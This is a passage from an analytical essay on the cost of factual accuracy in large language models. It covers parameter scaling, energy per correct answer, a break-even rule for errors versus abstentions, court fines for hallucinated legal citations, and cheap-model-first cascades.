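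Mixture-of-experts models weaken this relationship because knowledge depends mostly on total parameters, while computation depends on active ones. Accuracy rose by 14.5 points for every tenfold increase in their total size, almost the same rate as for dense models. If a developer could add experts without using more of them per token, the model could store more facts with hardly any extra computation.

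In practice, developers usually increase both total and active parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 5.6 times the total parameters of V4 Flash but only 3.8 times the active ones, and in September 2026 its output cost three times as much. Making a dense model 5.6 times larger would have required 5.6 times the computing. That helps explain why an additional correct answer from V4 Pro costs only about 2 cents, even though it gained only 6 points instead of the 11 expected from Li's trend.

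The provider still has to keep all the parameters in fast memory. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1,400 gigabytes at half a byte each. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so the model needs at least ten of them. A dense model with K3's 104 billion active parameters would need 52 gigabytes and fit on one.

At $3 an hour per chip, ten chips cost $720 a day whether or not anyone uses the model. That works out to less than a tenth of a cent per query at a million queries a day, but 72 cents per query at a thousand a day.

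### Do stored facts get cheaper as fast as skills?

Reasoning has become cheaper partly because small models can now do tasks that once required large ones. If the Densing Law is right that the skill that fits into a given number of parameters doubles every three and a half months, a model of fixed skill can shrink by a factor of about 11 each year. Li's data imply that a model with fixed knowledge can shrink by a factor of at most about 1.9 a year, and possibly not at all.

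Willison (2026) calls Qwen 3.8 27B "a truly astonishing model" after comparing it with far larger ones, including a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. If Qwen follows Li's trend, it would still score about 29 points lower on obscure facts than a model of that size. A customer may hardly notice the difference when coding, but would need to add web search to use Qwen as a reference work.

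The cost per fact can still fall if parameters become cheaper to run. Better chips, lower-precision storage, mixture-of-experts designs and competition between sellers all reduce the cost per parameter without requiring a model to store more facts per parameter.

GPT-4 provides a rough check on this. It scored 68.6% on Li's test, about 3 points above GPT-4o. GPT-4o later answered 24% of AA-Omniscience's questions correctly, so GPT-4 would probably have scored somewhere near 30% or below. Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025, answered 46% correctly without reasoning. The investor Tunguz (2025) puts the price of a million tokens, 80% of them input, at $36 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $1 for Gemini 3 Flash. The price of GPT-4's level of factual recall therefore fell by a factor of at least 36 in 33 months, or about 3.7 each year.

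That is a rapid fall, though well below the median of 50-fold a year that Epoch AI estimated for benchmark performance in general. It is a lower bound, since Gemini 3 Flash has considerably more factual knowledge than GPT-4 had and may not have been the cheapest model that matched GPT-4. Part of the fall may come from thinner profit margins instead of lower costs.

Prices fell less within one company's range. Anthropic cut the price per token by two-thirds between Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. But the newer model used 60% more tokens, so the cost of running the Index fell only by about half, from $3,100 to $1,500, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 36% to 46%. If the cost of running AA-Omniscience fell in proportion to that of the Index, the cost per correct answer fell by about 60%.

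A cheaper successor can also hallucinate more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 outperformed Opus 4.8 on the Intelligence Index at lower cost, even when run below its maximum setting. But its hallucination rate was 14 points higher. The Index now gives accuracy twice the weight of the hallucination rate, so a buyer who chooses the best Index score for the price could get a model that guesses more.

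### Energy per correct answer

The energy for each correct answer is the energy per query divided by accuracy. The table combines measured accuracy from the March 2026 list with estimated energy. The energy estimates are based on the earlier estimate for Kimi K3, 0.41 watt-hours for 500 tokens, scaled by each model's active parameters. Each answer is 100 tokens long, and the reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, writes another 1,000 tokens first.

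| | Active parameters | Correct | Wrong | Watt-hours per query | Watt-hours per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 8% | 38% | 0.006 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 19% | 60% | 0.055 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 25% | 67% | 0.029 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 31% | 62% | 0.32 | 1.0 |

The smallest model uses the least energy per correct answer, but only because each attempt uses so little. It answers fewer than one question in ten correctly, and running it repeatedly would not supply facts it never learned. Energy per correct answer is useful only for comparing models that are accurate enough for the job.

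The marginal figures are more informative. Moving from the 8-billion-parameter Llama to the 70-billion one takes about 0.4 watt-hours per additional correct answer, although the larger model also gives many more wrong answers. Moving from DeepSeek-V3 to R1, which has the same number of parameters but reasons before answering, takes about 5.5 watt-hours per additional correct answer, or 6 per wrong answer avoided. DeepSeek-V3 is also more accurate than the larger Llama and uses about half the energy, as one would expect of a mixture-of-experts model, which keeps all 671 billion parameters in memory but uses only a fraction of them for each token.

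These figures assume busy servers. With few simultaneous users, R1's figure could be closer to 10 watt-hours per correct answer. The comparison between V3 and R1 is more reliable than either number, because the same error would affect both. The comparison still depends on the assumed 1,000 reasoning tokens, and halving them would roughly halve the marginal figures.

Where a model runs can affect its energy use as much as its size does. The graphics card in the home-computer test used about 1.8 joules per token for a 4-billion-parameter model, or 0.05 watt-hours for a 100-token answer. Qwen3.5 4B answered 13% of AA-Omniscience's questions correctly, so with the same energy use per answer it would need about 0.4 watt-hours per correct answer, more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama on a busy server. Even the 5.5 watt-hours for an additional correct answer from R1 would cost only about 0.06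 cents in electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

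## When is a more accurate model worth its extra cost?

A more expensive model is worth buying when the wrong answers and abstentions it prevents would have cost more than the difference in price. In professional work, that difference is often a few cents a query, while an error can cost hundreds of dollars, so price rarely determines which model to buy. It matters more whether the more expensive model gives fewer wrong answers or only abstains less often. Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than the cheaper Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gives nearly five times as many wrong answers, so it is the better buy only if an error costs less than about 1.5 times as much as an abstention.

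### The decision rule

Errors and abstentions add to the price of running the model. On average, a query costs:

expected cost = C + w × H + a × A

- C is the price of running the model.
- w is the wrong-answer share, and H is the average harm of an error.
- a is the abstention share, and A is the cost of finding the answer another way, such as an employee's time.

Suppose model 2 costs more than model 1 but gives fewer wrong answers. Setting their expected costs equal gives the harm per error at which model 2 pays for itself:

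break-even harm = [(C₂ − C₁) + (a₂ − a₁) × A] / (w₁ − w₂)

Running GPT-5 at low instead of minimal effort costs about 48 cents more per 100 questions, prevents 15 wrong answers and adds 6 abstentions. If abstentions cost nothing, the extra effort pays for itself once an error does more than 3 cents of harm. If each abstention takes up 50 cents' worth of someone's time, that threshold rises to 23 cents.

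### Three uses of the same two models

Artificial Analysis' scores for Fable and Carbon supply the shares in the next table. The prices assume 1,000 output tokens per question.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Price per query | 5 cents | 2 cents |
| Correct | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | about 5% |
| Not attempted or only partly correct | 10% | about 37% |

The harm and look-up costs below are assumptions, except for the $500, which is the fine per invented citation that the Oregon Court of Appeals set in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (2025). The last two columns use unrounded shares and count partly correct answers as abstentions.

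| | Harm of an error | Cost of finding the answer another way | Expected cost with Fable | Expected cost with Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia question | 10 cents | 10 cents | 8 cents | 6 cents |
| Customer-service reply | $5 | $5 | $1.65 | $2.09 |
| Legal citation | $500 | $50 | $115 | $41 |

For trivia, Carbon is better value than Fable, even if errors do no harm. Fable abstains less often, which saves 2.7 cents of searching per question, but it costs 3 cents more.

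When a model abstains in customer service, an employee takes over, and a wrong reply is assumed to lead to a second contact that costs the same. Fable is cheaper because it passes on far fewer customers. It becomes more expensive if an error costs more than about $7.50, which a false promise easily could. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, as laoujin (2026) recounts, a tribunal made the airline pay damages and honour a policy its chatbot had invented.

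The $50 in the legal case is the cost of 15 minutes of a lawyer's time at $200 an hour. Carbon is better value when a false citation costs more than about $77. If a false citation costs $500, a lawyer who pays 3 cents extra for Fable and files its answers unchecked is about $74 worse off per citation.

These shares come from hard questions that the models answered from memory. A company chatbot that can read the company's policies should make fewer errors with either model. But legal research tools that retrieve documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A buyer should measure both shares on their own questions before using the rule.

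### When a person checks every answer

Checking changes which model is better. If a person checks every answer and catches every error, a wrong answer does no harm beyond the time it wastes, and the user has to find the right answer another way, just as after an abstention. With K as the cost of one check, the expected cost becomes:

expected cost = C + (1 − a) × K + (w + a) × A

Suppose a lawyer can check a citation in a minute and a half, for $5. The expected cost is then about $21 with Fable and $24 with Carbon, so the more accurate model is cheaper. Compared with filing unchecked answers, checking saves $94 per citation with Fable and $17 with Carbon, so in this example checking matters more than the choice of model.

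Fable attempts more questions than Carbon, so the lawyer has more answers to check. If each check takes more than about five minutes (about $17), Carbon becomes cheaper again.

The lawyer also has to catch at least 96% of Fable's errors for Fable to be better value, if each false citation the lawyer misses leads to a $500 fine. If the lawyer catches only 90%, the expected cost is about $30 with Fable and $26 with Carbon.

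Anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a filing for Oregon's appellate courts must verify that each cited case exists, that each quotation appears in it, and that each paraphrase is reasonable, according to a notice from the Oregon Judicial Department. Only the existence of a case is easy to check automatically. In *Ringo*, such a check would have caught the two invented cases but not the false statement of law that the brief attributed to a real one. The Oregon Court of Appeals charged $1,000 for that statement, as much as for the two invented cases together.

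### What errors have cost

Court rulings are a good source of dollar figures for the harm from hallucinations, because some judges have begun to fine lawyers for each invented citation or quotation. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that in *Doiban v. OLCC*, the fine under the *Ringo* formula came to at least $16,500 for 15 invented citations and nine invented quotations, but the court capped it at $10,000.

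The fine can be smaller than the other costs. In *Couvrette*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, lawyers filed briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. The fine followed the same formula and came to $15,500 (NWSidebar, *Parade of Horribles*, 2026). The other costs were $94,704 (Mealey's, *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees*, 2026). The total is about $110,200, or $4,800 for each false item.

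That average is a poor estimate of what an ordinary mistake costs. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*, the judge called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume" and found that one lawyer had attempted a cover-up. But the $4,800 leaves out the client's loss. The judge dismissed her $12 million suit, though nobody knows how much she would have won.

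Smaller sums are more common. In *Williams v. Honl*, the Oregon Court of Appeals (2026) ordered a party's attorneys to pay $8,044 towards the other side's legal fees. A Delaware judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Another Oregon court was satisfied with voluntary remedies from a firm that promptly admitted to two invented citations, according to NWSidebar.

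The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Of 23 decisions it lists from 12 to 25 May 2025, only nine ordered anyone to pay money. Many of the others ended with a warning, often to people who had no lawyer.

The number of such decisions has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's worldwide total at 712 in late December 2025. AFP's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* put it at 1,600, from 35 countries, in June 2026. By 12 October it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to a page by the vendor Vaquill AI. These totals count only errors that someone detected and a court wrote about. Calculating an error rate would also require the number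 of AI-assisted filings.

Consultancies have also had to withdraw work. According to the newsletter dustincoledata, Deloitte gave an Australian government department a A$439,000 report in August 2025 that contained invented quotations from a judge and citations of nonexistent papers. EY withdrew a report in May 2026 after 16 of its 27 citations were found to be fabricated, misattributed or broken. The price of a report gives an idea of how much can depend on a few unchecked references, though it doesn't measure the harm they do, since some of the work may still be usable.

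### Errors that nobody notices

How much a fine deters a lawyer depends on how likely someone is to spot the error. If opponents and judges noticed one false citation in ten, the expected fine for each would be $50 instead of $500. That is below the $77 at which Carbon becomes better value in the unchecked legal case. A lawyer who considered only the fine would then choose Fable and file nearly five times as many false citations. The unnoticed ones would harm clients, opponents and later readers of the court's decision.

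A company that estimates harm from complaints can make the same mistake. Suppose a wrong customer-service reply costs $20, but only a fifth of the affected customers complain. The company would estimate the average cost at $4 and choose Fable. At the true cost of $20, Fable costs $4.95 per query and Carbon $2.78.

An estimate of the harm from medical errors shows how large this effect can be. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, multiply the cost of a malpractice suit, about $500,000, by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to one. They estimate that a doctor faces one suit per 100,000 diagnoses, that two-thirds of suits involve a real error, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong:

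chance of a suit after an error = (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) = 1 in 1,500

This gives $333 per error, although the paper also rounds the estimate up to "about $1,000". Both figures measure what an error costs the doctor or insurer. They exclude even severe harm to patients who never sue, so a hospital that cares about patients should use a much higher number.

### Two ways to put a price on accuracy

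Zellinger and Thomson use the same decision rule but add a cost for delay. They call the harm of an error the "price of error" and define it as the amount a user would pay to avoid one. They define a "price of latency" and a "price of abstention" in the same way. They aim to choose between a cheap model that makes many errors and an expensive one that makes few. A chart of accuracy against cost isn't enough to make that choice, because neither model is better on both measures.

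One study tested three reasoning and three non-reasoning models on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. The reasoning models made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per query and took up to 10 times as long. If delay is ignored, they were better value once an error cost more than 1 cent according to the abstract, or 20 cents according to the main comparison of averages. Even 20 cents is a low threshold, since an error that makes a person redo five minutes of work costs more than that at any wage above $2.40 an hour.

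The cost of delay makes a large difference to whether a reasoning model is worth using. When waiting cost up to $5 a minute, reasoning models were generally the better choice only if an error cost more than $10. When waiting cost $10 a minute, that threshold rose to about $100.

Zellinger and Thomson conclude that for work people would otherwise do, a buyer should usually choose the most powerful model available. This advice is sound when more spending reliably reduces errors, as it did on their maths questions. It works less well for recalling facts, where longer reasoning often adds wrong answers and the model with the highest accuracy may also guess more. In the legal example, a buyer who followed it would choose Fable and, without checks, nearly triple the expected cost.

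Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, use a simpler measure:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability that the attempt is correct

If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds half the time, a correct answer costs 20 cents on average. The paper also includes the option of hiring a human expert, which limits the cost when a model has little or no chance of success. Its "frontier" is the lowest cost of a correct answer from any available model or the expert.

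Whether a more accurate model is worth its extra cost depends heavily on the task. For adding two-digit numbers, Llama 3.1 8B cost about 0.005 cents per correct answer, while the reasoning model o1 cost 1.9 cents, roughly 400 times as much. On difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond, with an expert available as a fallback, o1 was cheaper, with an average cost of $8.07 compared with $18.58 for the small Llama. Most of that money goes to the expert, so a model that solves more questions saves far more in expert fees than it costs to run.

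Erol and colleagues conclude that small models are the best value for basic calculation, large models for knowledge, and reasoning models for hard maths. Their table only partly supports this, since o1 and o3-mini both beat every large non-reasoning model on GPQA Diamond. They also found that the frontier cost for hard maths halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. Majority voting and asking a model to revise its answer rarely improved results enough to justify the cost.

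Zellinger and Thomson object that the formula treats each new attempt as an independent chance of success. If a model hasn't learned a museum's opening date, ten attempts will not produce it. The formula also assumes that the user can recognise a correct answer without spending time or money. That is often reasonable for a program that either passes its tests or fails them, but checking a fact can take as long as looking it up.

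Applied to average accuracy, cost-of-pass is 7.4 cents for Fable and 3.4 cents for Carbon. By this measure, Carbon would be the better choice in all three cases above, including customer service, where Fable saves 44 cents per query. Cost-of-pass doesn't include the harm an error causes, so the result is the same for a quiz as for a court filing.

### Asking the cheap model first

A buyer doesn't have to use one model for everything. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the software passes the question to a more expensive model only if the cheap one seems unsure. If the software passes on a share d of the questions, the average price is:

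price = C(small) + d × C(big)

GPT-6 Luna costs 0.05 cents per 1,000 output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs 4 cents. If every question went to Luna first and 30% were then forwarded to Astra, the average cost per question would be 1.25 cents, assuming 1,000 output tokens per response. That is 2.75 cents less than sending everything to Astra.

How many errors this adds depends on whether the cheap model passes on the right questions. Zellinger and Thomson express this as:

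cascade's error rate = (1 − d) × e(small) + d × e(big) + cov(big) − cov(small)

The first two terms give the error rate if the software passed on questions at random. The covariance cov(small) measures how strongly passing a question on coincides with an error by the small model, so it is large when that model can identify its doubtful answers. The other covariance, cov(big), rises when the big model also fails on the questions passed to it, in which case passing them on costs more but does little to reduce errors.

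Suppose the small model would get 30 questions in 100 wrong, the big one would get 10 wrong, and the big model's errors are spread evenly. The software passes 30 questions on to the big model and saves the 2.75 cents calculated above.

| Small model's errors among the questions passed on | Wrong answers per 100 | Big model alone is better value if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 30, the same as chance | 24 | 20 cents |
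| 20 of 30 | 13 | 92 cents |
| All 30 | 3 | – |

In the last row, the cascade is cheaper than the large model and makes fewer errors, so the large model alone is never better value. Real models fall short of this because the questions a small model gets wrong tend to be hard for a large one too. The small model's confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but it doesn't need to be perfectly calibrated.

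In Zellinger and Thomson's tests, sending every question to the big model was usually better value once an error cost more than 10 cents. The exception was a cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B, which beat the big model alone even when an error cost as much as $10,000. This Llama did poorly by itself but was unusually good at judging whether its own answers were right. It also graded all the models' answers, which may have biased the results in its favor, though it had the reference answers. The test used only 250 questions, too few to measure the small differences in error rate that would matter at $10,000 per error.

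A small model can learn to judge its own answers well. Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to state its confidence, and it was about as well calibrated on SimpleQA as Grok 4. In a cascade, a small model whose confidence is low enough can also abstain at once instead of passing on a question that the big model is unlikely to answer. *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk* (2024) found that abstaining early cut cost by 7% and delay by 6% in a test with two Llama 3 models on multiple-choice questions.

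### The case against paying more

The price of a query leaves out costs to other people, such as the damage from pollution caused by generating electricity. An answer with 5,000 reasoning tokens uses about 4.5 watt-hours by the earlier estimate for Kimi K3. If each kilowatt-hour produces 400 grams of carbon dioxide and each tonne does $200 of damage, that answer does about 0.04 cents of climate damage. This is small even beside the 3-cent difference between Fable and Carbon, so it would rarely change the choice of model for one query, though it adds up over billions of queries. The estimate leaves out local effects such as water use and pressure on the power grid, which depend on where the data centre is.

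Errors also harm other people, and this harm can be much larger. The Oregon Court of Appeals wrote that every hour it spends on false citations is taken from other cases. According to AFP, New York judge Linda Kevins warned that such errors waste the time and money of both the court and the opposing party. In a case described by Law360, a judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations (*Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). Where a better model prevents errors like these, the harm it spares others is another reason to pay more for it.

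A more accurate model may not reduce undetected errors, because people may check its answers less carefully. The share of answers that are wrong and unnoticed is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that users miss. If a new model cuts wrong answers from 20% to 10%, but its users miss 10% of the errors instead of 5%, then 1% of all answers are still wrong and unnoticed, even though the buyer has paid more.

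Trust in a model can replace checking, as happened in one court case reported by AFP. A law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft of a brief. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, because he believed it was accurate. The brief still contained seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, and the judge fined him $1,000. One case doesn't show how common this is, but an organisation that switches to a better model can test whether its own staff check less carefully by adding known errors to a sample of answers before and after the change and counting how many they miss.
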